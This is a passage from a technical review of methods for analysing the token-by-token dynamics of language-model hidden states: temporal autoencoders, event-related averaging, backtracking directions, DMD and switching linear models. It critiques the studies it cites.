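To see whether the two parts differ in speed, the researchers used a Fourier transform to split the activations for short stories into slow and fast halves with about equal energy. They compared the codes with each half using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between tokens in one representation matches the pattern in another. A value of 1 means the patterns match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

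| Code | Similarity to slow activity | Similarity to fast activity |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The separation is clear, but the predictable part is a weighted average over past tokens, so it would be smooth even if the method had learned nothing about language, just as the output of untrained attention is. Comparing it with a plain running average of the hidden states would show what the learned attention adds.

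To test whether the codes follow events, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and label the boundaries. Predictable codes were much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events, whereas the new codes and most SAE codes had low similarity in both cases. When the researchers clustered the codes of another story, the clusters of predictable codes corresponded to consecutive passages that matched its events, while the SAE clusters grouped repeated words such as "and".

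Two simpler explanations remain. Tokens in the same event are also closer together, so any representation that changes smoothly from token to token would make them more similar. Comparing pairs of tokens the same distance apart, within and across events, would control for this. Also, one example story switches from a conversation about stars to Python code, and a change that large in vocabulary and format is easy to detect without following the plot. Using stories that change event while keeping the same vocabulary would address this problem.

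The other main test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation that later words overturn. In "The old man the boat", "man" first looks like a noun but is a verb. In the control sentence, "The sailors man the boat", it is clearly a verb. The researchers compared the average codes for the subject, verb and object phrases in 50 such pairs. The similarities between predictable codes were nearly the same in both versions, while those between SAE codes changed considerably. *Priors in Time* concludes that the predictable part captures the correct parse.

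That conclusion is too strong. The words "the boat" come too late to correct the hidden state at "man". The state could represent both readings, as the paper suggests, but a code that changes little from word to word would also give similar results for both sentences. A better test would be to train a classifier to predict the part of speech of "man" from the codes at later tokens and check whether the prediction changes once "the boat" appears.

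A third test changed the activations. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words. The predictable codes clearly reproduced the grid. Replacing the predictable code at the last token with the one for another word shifted the model's predictions to that word's neighbours for four of the nine words. Replacing the new code instead did this for two of those four. This is the best evidence that the predictable part contains information the model uses, though replacing the predictable code failed for the other five words.

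The method also worked less well deeper in the network. At layer 26 of Llama's 32, the new part came to account for most of the reconstruction during training. *Priors in Time* suggests that late layers discard context that is no longer useful for predicting the next token. Skrill and Norman-Haignere, in contrast, found that words influence GPT-2's late layers for longer than its early ones. Apart from the difference in models, one possible explanation is that a late hidden state depends on a distant word without resembling any earlier hidden state. Swapping words would then reveal the dependence, but averaging past hidden states would not.

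### Later temporal autoencoders

Other researchers have kept the ordinary SAE encoder but changed how they train it. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the features into a high-level group and a low-level group before training. An additional loss makes the high-level features similar at adjacent tokens and different between separate text samples. Without the second requirement, the features could satisfy the first by never changing. A variant pairs each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, to encourage longer persistence. The published version of *Priors in Time* renames its method "Temporal SAE", so the name can refer to either method.

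*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has since used the two-group method to study how reinforcement learning changes reasoning. It repeats the method's central assumption, that meaning changes slowly across tokens while syntax and individual words change quickly. This assumption often fails, since a denial can change the meaning of a passage in one word and a list's formatting can stay the same for a page. In the Gemma experiment, many of the slowest directions tracked formatting and templates rather than meaning, so a feature's persistence is not evidence that it is abstract.

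*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* criticises both earlier methods for fixing the division in advance and instead learns a separate timescale for each feature. The Gemma results support this criticism, since timescales in the slow subspace ranged from about ten tokens to several hundred, with no obvious place to divide slow from fast. But a learned timescale still depends on the training text. A feature for legal language would appear slower in contracts than in news articles that quote them briefly, even if the model processed each sentence the same way.

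## Averaging activations around an event

Autocorrelations and integration windows describe a unit's typical behaviour over whole texts. To study one kind of event, such as a surprising word or a change of mind, an analyst can take the activations around each occurrence, line them up and average them, as neuroscientists have long done with EEG.

### Why averaging works for EEG

An event-related potential is the average EEG response to one kind of event. The response to a single word is much smaller than the brain's ongoing activity, but it recurs at about the same delay each time. Unrelated activity is equally likely to push the voltage up or down at that delay, so averaging N trials keeps the response and divides the standard deviation of the background by √N. If the response is 4 microvolts and the background has a standard deviation of 20 microvolts, the response is hard to see in a single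 trial. Averaging 100 trials reduces that standard deviation to 2 microvolts, and averaging 400 reduces it to 1.

*Understanding language-elicited EEG data by predicting it from a fine-tuned language model* (Schwartz and Mitchell, 2019) describes six such responses to words. The best known is the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. Researchers measure it against a baseline, usually from just before the word, and often reduce it to the mean voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds. Responses that overlap in time can cancel or mask each other. *A Framework for Decoding Event-Related Potentials from Text* (2019) points out that averaging over a wide window can also hide a brief effect.

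### The procedure for a model

The analyst first defines the event by a rule that does not use the activations, such as every "but" that joins two clauses. Let τ be the position of one such event and x the series from its text. For each offset k, say from −10 to 20 tokens, the event-related average is

e(k) = average over events of (x(τ + k) − b)

where b is the baseline, such as the mean of x over the ten tokens before the event. The analyst then computes the same average around matched non-events and subtracts it. This step is essential because a model responds to every token, so an average around any kind of word will have some shape. Good non-events occur at similar positions in the text and in the sentence, and use words of similar frequency.

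Subtracting a baseline removes differences in level between texts but adds the baseline's noise. With a one-token baseline, subtraction changes the variance from σ² to 2σ²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the baseline and the later value. Subtraction therefore reduces the variance only if r is above 0.5. A longer baseline is better for a unit whose activation changes quickly from token to token.

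A model produces the same activations every time it runs on a fixed text, so the average has to be taken over different texts, to remove the effect of their content. Twenty events from one article share much of their content, so averaging them removes less of it than averaging twenty events from separate articles. Content may also be related to the event. "However" is more common in formal writing, for example, so an average over 10,000 instances of it would still include the effect of formality. The best remedy is to create the events by inserting or swapping words in otherwise identical texts.

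### A reversal word against a matched connective

Suppose an analyst wants to know how "but" affects a projection that is high for praise and low for complaints. The analyst takes four hotel reviews and makes two versions of each, one with "but" and one with "and" in the same place. The numbers below are invented.

| Opening of the review | Token before | At "but" | At "and" | "But" minus "and" |
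|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 4 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Praise | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Complaint | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Complaint | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The differences in the last column average zero, although "but" has a clear effect in every review. It lowers the projection after praise and raises it after a complaint. Reversing the signs for the complaints gives an average of −2.5, with a standard error of 0.29. Real reviews would vary much more. If the standard deviation between reviews were 5, the analyst would need 100 reviews to bring the standard error down to 0.5.

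After the same reversal of signs, the projection changes by an average of −3.5 from the preceding token to "but". It changes by −1 at "and", the control, so part of the apparent response to "but" occurs at both connectives.

To follow the effect over later tokens, the analyst should use the same continuation in both versions, such as "the rooms", which fits after either word. If the model generates its own continuation for each version, the later activations will also reflect differences between the continuations.

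### Cancellation and chance in many dimensions

Changes in whole hidden states can cancel just as the projections did. If half of the events move the state in one direction and half move it equally far in the opposite direction, the mean vector doesn't move. Averaging the size of each movement avoids this, but sizes are never negative, so noise no longer averages to zero. The analyst therefore needs to compare the average size with the average at non-events.

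The difference between two mean vectors can also be large by chance. For example, if activations have 4,096 coordinates that contain only independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the means of two groups of 100 events differ by a vector of length about √(4,096 × 2/100), or 9. Projecting the same events onto this vector puts the group means about nine standard deviations apart. Events from other texts, projected onto the same vector, do not show this separation.

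### Differences before the event

A left-to-right model can't use later tokens, so in the example above every activation before the connective is identical in the two versions. Any difference there would point to an error in the code or the alignment. The two versions therefore share the same baseline, and subtracting it doesn't change the contrast.

Naturally occurring events are different because the preceding text makes some more likely than others. In generated text, the model's activations also help determine which events occur, so a difference before the event may only reflect this selection. Suppose a projection follows the first-order autoregressive model with ρ = 0.9, and the model writes "Wait" whenever the projection is two standard deviations below its mean. The event-related average, in standard deviations from the mean, is −2 at "Wait" and −2 × 0.9⁵, or −1.18, both five tokens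 earlier and five tokens later. The curve falls before "Wait" and rises afterwards even if the word has no effect on the projection.

To measure the effect of the word, the analyst can stop the model just before it writes "Wait", force it to continue with either "Wait" or "So", and compare the activations from that token on. The choice of which token counts as offset zero also matters. If it is "Wait", a difference at offset −1 is almost inevitable in the last layer, because the model computes the probability of "Wait" from the hidden state at the preceding token.

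### Overlapping events

Responses to closely spaced events add up. Suppose "Wait" has no effect on a unit, a comma raises it by 4, and a comma follows half of the instances of "Wait". The average around "Wait" then shows a response of 2 one token later. Regression can assign this response to the comma:

x(t) = Σ r_W(k) W(t − k) + Σ r_C(k) C(t − k) + noise

Here W(t) is 1 at each "Wait" and 0 elsewhere, C(t) does the same for commas, and the sums run over offsets k starting at zero. Least squares finds the response curves r_W and r_C that together fit best. In this example, it gives 0 for "Wait" and 4 for the comma. If a comma followed every "Wait" and occurred nowhere else, no method could separate the two responses. EEG researchers use a similar model, usually called the temporal response function, for continuous stimuli such as speech (*Investigating the Timescales of Language Processing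 with EEG and Language Models*, 2024).

### Predicting human EEG is a different task

Few studies average a language model's activations around events along the token axis. Many more use a model to predict human event-related potentials. Schwartz and Mitchell fine-tuned a recurrent language model on EEG from people reading 205 sentences. When they trained it on one potential at a time, it explained 20% to 34% of the variance in each of the six potentials. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Similarity between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing*, predicted EEG from the embeddings of 16 models. *LLMs Electrified* compared early and deep layers with the N400 and a later response.

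These results show that activations contain information related to the brain's response, but not that the model has a similar response. Schwartz and Mitchell's network also received each word's length and log probability, which might account for part of its success. Xiao and colleagues compare EEG with a "trajectory" through the model's layers, so their comparison doesn't show how activations change from token to token either.

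### Activation updates and the N400

A more direct analogy treats the N400 as the amount by which a word changes a network's activations. Rabovsky, Hansen and McClelland (2018), in *Modelling the N400 brain potential as change in a probabilistic representation of meaning*, proposed this for a small network that revises its representation of a described event word by word. If a_i(n) is the activation of unit i after word n, the update is

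U(n) = Σ |a_i(n) − a_i(n − 1)|

An unexpected word changes the representation much more than an expected one does. The formula adds up absolute changes, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel.

Lindborg and Rabovsky (2021), in *Meaning in brains and machines*, extended the idea to natural sentences and a large language model, GPT-2. In one quantitative and four qualitative experiments, the updates matched several known N400 effects but not all of them.

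A partial match is unsurprising, because the formula measures something different in a transformer. In Rabovsky's network, each word revises the same set of activations. GPT-2 computes a separate hidden state for each token, so the difference between neighbouring states includes the difference between the two words themselves. A rare noun after "the" could produce a large "update" even if it was easy to predict. An analyst can remove this effect by keeping the last two words the same and varying only the earlier context, as in "She sweetened her tea with sugar" and "She repaired her car with sugar".

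Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, tested whether Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, responds to implausible words. They used 1,520 sentences of the same form, half of which ended implausibly, such as "The baker near the school bakes sunlight." For each layer, they averaged all activations across all tokens into one number per sentence and trained a classifier on it. The classifiers performed near chance in the lowest third of the layers and best at layer 22 of 32, with an AUROC of 0.723. At that layer, the classifier had a 72.3% chance of ranking a randomly chosen implausible sentence above a randomly chosen plausible one.

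Averaging over tokens and coordinates weakens this test. The tokens before the final word have the same activations in both versions of a sentence, so including them dilutes the difference. Averaging over coordinates amounts to projecting onto one arbitrary direction. The final words also differ, so the classifier might partly be distinguishing words like "sunlight" from words like "bread". Using each noun as a plausible ending in some sentences and an implausible one in others would rule that out. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou compare the late layers with the late timing of the N400, but layer depth is not time along the text. An event-related average would use the activations at the final word, and at later words if the sentence continued.

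### What precedes backtracking

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Hmm", and these interruptions are natural events to average around. The closest result to an event-related average is in *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026), which examines whether Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, represents how well its current approach is going.

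To find a direction for this, they used 300 synthetic conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash". In the first paragraph written after the model discovered the rule, they subtracted the mean activation before the event (in this example, the dash) from the mean after it. At layers 21 and 22, the resulting direction separated tokens before and after the event with an AUROC above 0.95 for 25 new rules. This test alone is not conclusive, because a direction that tracked position in the paragraph could also pass it.

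Jiang and colleagues then generated ten solutions to each of 455 competition mathematics problems. Of the 4,550 solutions, 1,584 contained a backtracking phrase. These solutions had lower projections on average, and the projection dropped sharply just before the phrase. The drop is consistent with a loss of confidence, but it could also come from selecting positions near the end of a sentence. "Wait" usually starts a sentence, so the token before it is often a full stop or line break, and the projection may be lower at any sentence end. Computing the same average around sentences that begin with "So" would show how much of the drop is specific to backtracking.

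The comparison between whole solutions has a related problem, because the two groups differ in length and probably in difficulty. Jiang and colleagues compared them in bands of 500 tokens, using only the solutions long enough to reach each band. The groups still differed, since 83% of the backtracking solutions reached the band from 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, compared with 45% of the others. Comparing solutions to the same problem would be fairer. Adding the direction to the activations made backtracking less common and subtracting it made backtracking more common, which is better evidence that the direction matters.

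In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) compared a better-matched pair of events. They aligned activations on sentences in which a model proposes an answer, then compared the last such sentence in each solution with earlier ones. In three models with 32 billion parameters, a backtracking word followed at least 50% of the earlier proposals but only about 2% of the final ones. The models seldom changed their answer, since 84 to 89% of solutions contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times.

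From these events they computed two directions. The first was the difference between the mean activations at final and earlier proposals. For the second, they prompted the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then subtracted the mean activation for low ratings from the mean for high ones. On separate test solutions, adding or subtracting either direction changed the probability of a backtracking word by similar amounts, between 0.22 and 0.43. But rated confidence differed by 4.3 to 6.1 points between adding and subtracting the second direction, and by only 0.6 to 1.2 points for the first.

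The contrast between final and earlier proposals therefore captures something that influences backtracking, but not mainly the model's reported confidence. It may also capture position, because a final proposal always comes last. A more closely matched contrast would compare, for instance, third proposals after which the model stopped with third proposals after which it continued.

The difference can arise well before the event. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, took a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged its activations at various offsets before backtracking, and subtracted the overall average. The direction that best induced backtracking came from activations 13 to 8 tokens before it, usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

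They obtained a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.74) by giving the same texts to the original Llama model, which does not backtrack. Adding this direction to the reasoning model worked about as well. The original model was not deciding whether to backtrack at those tokens, so its activations could only reflect the text it was given. A difference in activations before an event is therefore not by itself evidence that the model has begun to decide.

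An average can also be a poor guide to single events. When Ward and colleagues projected individual texts onto the direction from the original model, the direction was active at many tokens where no backtracking followed and sometimes inactive where backtracking occurred. They suggest it is one of several signals that jointly lead to backtracking.

### Errors and changes of scene

Inserting errors avoids the problem of selection. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B correct and corrupted solutions to 225 programming problems and averaged the projection over the tokens after the fault. The average was higher for the correct code, with a Cohen's d of 1.05 when the corruption was shuffled lines and 0.69 when it was variable names replaced with single letters. The separation was weaker for ordinary bugs and syntax errors. These averages don't show whether the projection falls at the faulty token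 or only later, when the fault has consequences. Plotting the projection at each offset from a single inserted bug would show which, provided the code after the bug stayed the same.

The same method would suit scene changes in a story. Temporal Feature Analysis compared its codes within and across story events, but did not align them to the event boundaries. An analyst could measure the similarity between each hidden state and the average of the ten states before a boundary, then plot it against the state's position relative to the boundary. Scene changes often coincide with paragraph breaks, so paragraph breaks within a scene are the natural control.

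### Information peaks at "thinking" words

An analyst can also find unusual moments in the activations first and then check which words occur there. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, did this with six reasoning models on 100 mathematics problems. At each step, they estimated the mutual information between the last-layer hidden state and a representation of the correct answer, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They defined a peak as any value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile.

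Peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of the steps, depending on the model. They often coincided with words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which Qian and colleagues call thinking tokens. The models' non-reasoning counterparts had less pronounced peaks.

The number of peaks is not surprising, because a smooth but skewed distribution could produce nearly the whole reported range without any distinct class of informative moments. By the same rule, 0.35% of values from a normal distribution are peaks, as are 4.8% of values from an exponential one.

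The peaks may also occur at these words for a simpler reason. The hidden state at each step predicts the next token, so a peak assigned to the word "So" occurs before the model has read that word, often at the end of the previous sentence. If the representation of the answer also comes from the end of a text, the two states may be similar because both predict the start of a new sentence. Replacing the correct answer with the answer to a different problem would test this. If the peaks remained, they would not reflect information about the correct answer.

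Qian and colleagues also prevented the models from generating thinking tokens, and accuracy fell substantially. Banning the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens had little effect, but the models may rarely use those tokens, so equally common words would be a better comparison. The result suggests that thinking tokens help the models reason, but it doesn't show that the peaks do.

### Changes by step and layer in correct and incorrect reasoning

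Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, averaged over whole solutions instead of windows around an event. They measured how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next at the same layer, and from one layer to the next at the same token:

D_time(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖, D_layer(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖

They stretched or compressed every solution to a common length and subtracted the average for incorrect solutions from the average for correct ones. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, both kinds of change, D_time and D_layer, were mostly larger in correct solutions, especially near the end. The differences in D_time extended across many of the higher layers, while those in D_layer were concentrated in a few. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, showed little difference between correct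 and incorrect solutions.

Rescaling the solutions aligns only their beginnings and ends. One per cent of the text is 5 tokens in a short solution and 50 in a long one, so averaging would blur out a brief response to "Wait". The late difference might also come from how solutions end, since a correct one may finish with a formatted answer, while an incorrect one may end with the model still trying alternatives. Aligning all solutions on the sentence that states the final answer would help separate the effects of format from those of reasoning.

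Furuya and Tanimura then reduced each solution to one score, called StALT. At each token, they averaged D_time over layers, with weights proportional to the exponential of D_layer, and then averaged the result over tokens. A layer with a D_layer of 50 gets 148 times the weight of one with a D_layer of 45, so the score may depend mostly on one or two layers.

The table gives the average AUROC over five reasoning models for ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. The token count ranks shorter solutions higher.

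| Benchmark | StALT | Mean D_time | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Weighting the layers helps, but the score predicts correctness no better than counting tokens. It still had some predictive value among solutions of similar length in the one model and benchmark that Furuya and Tanimura checked, so it measures more than length. It could still reflect wording, since a solution that keeps repeating itself may have smaller changes between neighbouring tokens whatever the quality of its reasoning. Furuya and Tanimura excluded the embedding layer because changes there reflect only which tokens follow one another, but higher layers retain some of that information. Comparing the score with the same measure on the embeddings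 would show how much the higher layers add.

In Qwen3-4B, switching on the model's thinking mode raised the score. Putting more of a worked solution into the prompt lowered it among both correct and incorrect solutions. The average over all solutions recovered despite this decline when the prompt contained the full working, because more of the answers were correct and correct answers had higher scores. Training the model on worked solutions to the test problems raised accuracy slightly while the score fell steadily, so a correct answer does not require larger changes between tokens.

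## Fitting linear and switching models to activation sequences

An event-related average describes what happens around one kind of event, while a state-space model gives a rule for predicting every state in a series from the one before it. An analyst can use the rule to calculate rhythms and decay rates, or test whether different parts of a text follow different rules.

A transformer's latest hidden state does not determine the next one, so without further evidence, a fitted rule can be treated only as a summary of the recorded activations. The rule may also correspond to something the network computes and uses, or it may only reflect the format of the text, such as the alternation of sentences and equations in a worked solution.

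### From one coefficient to a matrix

The first-order autoregressive model predicts a single series with one coefficient, ρ. The version for many units replaces ρ with a matrix:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + b + noise

Each row of A holds the weights with which all the units at one token predict one unit at the next. To fit A, the analyst subtracts each unit's mean, which takes care of b, and places the states at tokens 1 to T−1 side by side as the columns of a matrix X. The states at tokens 2 to T form a matrix Y. The least-squares solution is

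A = Y X⁺

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, a substitute for the inverse that also works when X is not square.

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a method from fluid mechanics, then finds the eigenvectors of A. Each eigenvector, or mode, is an activation pattern that A only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks by 10% per token. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, r·exp(±iθ), and each pair describes an oscillation with a period of 2π/θ tokens and an amplitude that changes by a factor of r per token.

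For example, the eigenvalue pair 0.95·exp(±2πi/10) produces an oscillation with a period of ten tokens, whose amplitude halves every ln 0.5/ln 0.95, or about 13.5, tokens. If the two coordinates start at 1 and 0, the first is −0.77 after five tokens and 0.60 after ten. Independent noise in the recording makes the fitted half-life too short, just as it shortens autocorrelation timescales.

A first-order model of a single unit can't reproduce this cycle, because its one coefficient allows only decay, growth or alternation in sign. Adding a term for the previous value makes the cycle possible, and x(t+1) = 1.54 x(t) − 0.90 x(t−1) has the same pair of eigenvalues. Higher-order DMD does this for whole hidden states by stacking several consecutive states into one longer vector.

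Koopman methods extend DMD to nonlinear rules. Suppose x shrinks by 10% per token and y follows y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + x(t)². A matrix acting on x, y and x² reproduces this, because x² is multiplied by 0.81 at each token, but no matrix acting on x and y alone can. Choosing the extra functions is the hard part, since a large enough set can fit anything.

### A perfect fit to any text

Suppose an analyst records hidden states for 256 tokens, each with 1,536 coordinates. This gives 255 transitions, so each row of A has 1,536 weights to satisfy 255 equations. If no state is an exact linear combination of the others, some matrix A predicts every transition without error. The same is true if the states are shuffled or replaced with random numbers.

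The eigenvalues of this matrix are just as uninformative. The matrix sends each state to the next, and because the 256 mean-subtracted states sum to zero, it must also send the last state back to the first. Applying it 256 times therefore returns every state to itself. Its 255 nonzero eigenvalues all have a magnitude of exactly 1, and their periods are those of the Fourier transform, from 256 tokens down to 2. Any text of that length gives the same eigenvalues, which an analyst could easily mistake for rhythms that never fade.

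To avoid this trap, the analyst should fit the rule to many texts, usually after reducing the states to a few dozen dimensions, and score it on texts not used in the fit. The usual score is R², the share of variance that the predictions explain. Slow series are easy to predict, so the analyst should also compare the score with simple baselines. If r is the lag-one autocorrelation, predicting no change (persistence) gives an R² of 2r − 1, and multiplying each unit's current value by r gives r². At r = 0.9, these baselines are 0.80 and 0.81. A full matrix has to beat both to provide evidence that units help predict one another.

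Forecasting several tokens ahead is a stricter test of a rhythm than forecasting only the next token. The ten-token cycle above predicts a change of sign after five tokens, whereas a persistence forecast predicts no change.

### DMD on hidden states

In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) use DMD to find the words that matter most in text classification. They fine-tuned a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model to recognise positive and negative reviews, hateful posts and fake news. For each input of 15 to 100 tokens, they recorded the output of one feedforward network, subtracted the activation that the prompt template alone produced, and fitted DMD to the result. They then scored each token by how far the activation moved along the five strongest modes.

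The modes reproduced the recorded activations with a relative error of 0.06 to 0.13, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that the linear approximation is quite accurate. But they measured the error on the same input they had fitted. That input has far fewer tokens than the activations have coordinates, so the error could have been low whatever the activations were. Repeating the fit on shuffled activations would show how much the accuracy depends on their order.

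The comparison with PCA is more informative, because PCA ignores token order when it finds its directions. Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank the important words, and DMD recovered more of them than PCA in 10 of 12 settings. The margins were small, such as 68% against 66% for negative reviews in Llama, and the DMD results come from the best of four variants. When the researchers masked each method's top-ranked words, the classifier lost more accuracy with PCA's words than with DMD's in 7 of 9 settings. Masking is the better test of which words the classifier relies on, so modelling the sequence seems to add little here.

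*ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses eigenvalues to train a model rather than to describe it. Reinforcement learning tends to make a reasoning model's outputs increasingly uniform, and the researchers wanted to keep its internal computation varied. They note that ordinary DMD overfits long recordings of hidden states, so they first learned 50 nonlinear functions of the last-layer state and fitted a Koopman matrix to those. During training, they rewarded variance among the magnitudes of the matrix's eigenvalues, but only for responses that scored better than average.

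On six mathematics benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy from 27.1% under standard training to 32.4% with Llama 3.2 3B, and from 44.1% to 52.3% with Qwen3-4B. It is less clear what the rewarded quantity measures. If every pattern were steady or fading, all magnitudes would lie between 0 and 1, and their variance could not exceed 0.25. Zhang and colleagues start to restrain a response only when its score passes 10, which by their definition requires an eigenvalue above 6. Such an eigenvalue describes a pattern that grows more than sixfold at each token. The 50 functions only take values between 0 and 1, so no pattern in the recording can keep growing at that rate. Large scores probably reflect numerical instability in the fit.

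The score of a single response also did not correlate strongly with its correctness. Giving the eigenvalue reward more weight made the model's word choices more random. This randomness does not appear to explain all of the gains, because rewarding it directly worked less well in a comparison on a vision-language model.

### Letting the rule switch

One linear rule may be too simple for a text that restates a problem, calculates and then checks the result. A switching model has several rules, and a hidden regime s determines which one applies:

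z(t+1) = A_s z(t) + b_s + noise

Here z is the hidden state reduced to a few dimensions. The table T gives the probability of staying in each regime or switching to each of the others.

The analyst has to estimate the regimes and the rules together. The usual method, expectation-maximisation (EM), starts from a guess at the rules and computes the probability of each regime at each step. It then refits every rule by least squares, weighting each transition by the probability that the rule's regime was active, and updates T. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

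Suppose one regime follows z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + 0.5 and pulls z towards 5, while another follows z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) − 0.5 and pulls z towards −5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If z is 2, the upward regime gives a predicted next value of 2.3 and the downward regime gives 1.3. If the next value is actually 2.1, it is 3.3 times as likely under the upward regime. But if the downward regime was active just before, and regimes stay the same 90% of the time, the probability of a switch is only 27%. Later values can change this estimate, because EM uses the whole sequence.

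This use of later values can inflate R², because even noise looks predictable when the analyst assigns regimes using the values to be predicted. For example, if the analyst splits independent standard normal values into two regimes by sign, predicting each regime's mean, about ±0.8, explains 64% of the variance. The inflation is usually smaller in many dimensions, but a fair test still requires the analyst to infer each regime from past states alone.

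Adding regimes never worsens the best possible fit to the training data, so analysts penalise the number of parameters. The most common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 log L + p log N

Here L is the likelihood of the data, p is the number of parameters and N is the number of transitions. The analyst chooses the number of regimes that gives the lowest BIC. In 40 dimensions, each regime has 1,600 weights, 40 offsets and 820 noise parameters. With 40,000 transitions, an extra regime must raise log L by about 13,000, or 0.33 per transition, to lower the BIC.

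BIC selects a model that fits well with few parameters, so the number of states in that model need not match the number of distinct modes in the network. For example, approximating a single nonlinear rule takes several linear pieces.

### Four regimes between sentences

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted a switching model to reasoning texts from eight language models. They recorded the last-layer state at the end of each sentence, which gave about 40,000 transitions from 9,800 texts, about four per text. They reduced the states to 40 principal components, which explained about half the variance, and chose four regimes using BIC and a similar criterion. The table shows how well this model and simpler versions predicted the next state in held-out texts.

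| Fitted model | R² |
|---|---|
| One linear rule, all coordinates | 0.51 |
| One linear rule, 40 components | 0.58 |
| Four regimes, all coordinates | 0.60 |
| Four regimes, 40 components, constant offsets only | 0.35 |
| Four regimes, 40 components | 0.74 |

The fairest comparison is between the models with one rule and four rules using the same 40 components, which gives a gain of 0.16. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.68 for the full model, which would make the gain 0.10. The paper does not report a plain persistence baseline. The closest is the version with constant offsets, which predicts the next state by adding a fixed step for each regime to the current state. Carson and Reisizadeh define the regime probabilities in terms of past states, but the algorithm they name for computing them also uses later states, so the gain may be inflated.

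Carson and Reisizadeh's main evidence for separate regimes is that the errors of a single linear rule form clusters. The way they assembled the data could also produce clusters. The texts come from different models and benchmarks, which may have different typical errors. They also discarded transitions where the state moved little, and removing small changes from a single bell curve leaves two humps. They interpret the regimes as phases such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together, but do not test this against labelled sentences.

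A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B's activations on school mathematics had an R² of 0.73 on the same model and task, 0.65 on another task, and 0.48 on Mistral-7B doing the same mathematics. The principal components of two language models have no natural correspondence, so much of the 0.48 may come from something generic, such as how strongly the leading components persist along the sequence.

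In another experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into reasoning texts of about 50 sentences by Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B. After each sentence, they asked the language model whether the false claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". A three-regime model predicted with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma whether the language model would end up accepting the claim. The best baseline, a recurrent network, reached 68% and 65% in the paper's table, though the text gives baseline accuracies of up to 78%.

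These regimes track something relevant to behaviour. But the experimenters decided when the misinformation appeared, so a regime that simply corresponded to misleading sentences in the text would also predict the outcome.

### Comparing base models with reasoning models

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, asked whether training for reasoning changes these regimes. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They also compared Qwen2.5-32B with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The models wrote solutions to problems from three mathematics benchmarks and one broader test of knowledge. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, in a middle layer and the final layer.

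To reduce the dimensions, they used CEBRA, a method from neuroscience. It trains a small network to give similar vectors to chosen pairs of states, in this case from neighbouring sentences, and different vectors to states from distant sentences or other problems. For a vector z, its partner z′ and the contrasting vectors z_j, training minimises

−log [exp(z·z′/τ) / (exp(z·z′/τ) + Σ exp(z·z_j/τ))]

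where τ controls how strongly the closest contrasting vectors count. This makes trajectories smoother and could create persistent regimes by itself. As a control, Harrasse and colleagues retrained the network with random pairs of non-neighbouring sentences from the same solution. The reasoning models still had more persistent regimes in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

The table shows the main results, averaged over benchmarks, with the number of regimes chosen by BIC. Persistence is the share of steps at which the regime stays the same. The effective number of regimes gives less weight to rarely used ones. Transition structure measures how far T is from uniform random switching.

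| Model pair | Persistence, base → reasoning | Effective regimes | Transition structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.78 → 0.77 | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

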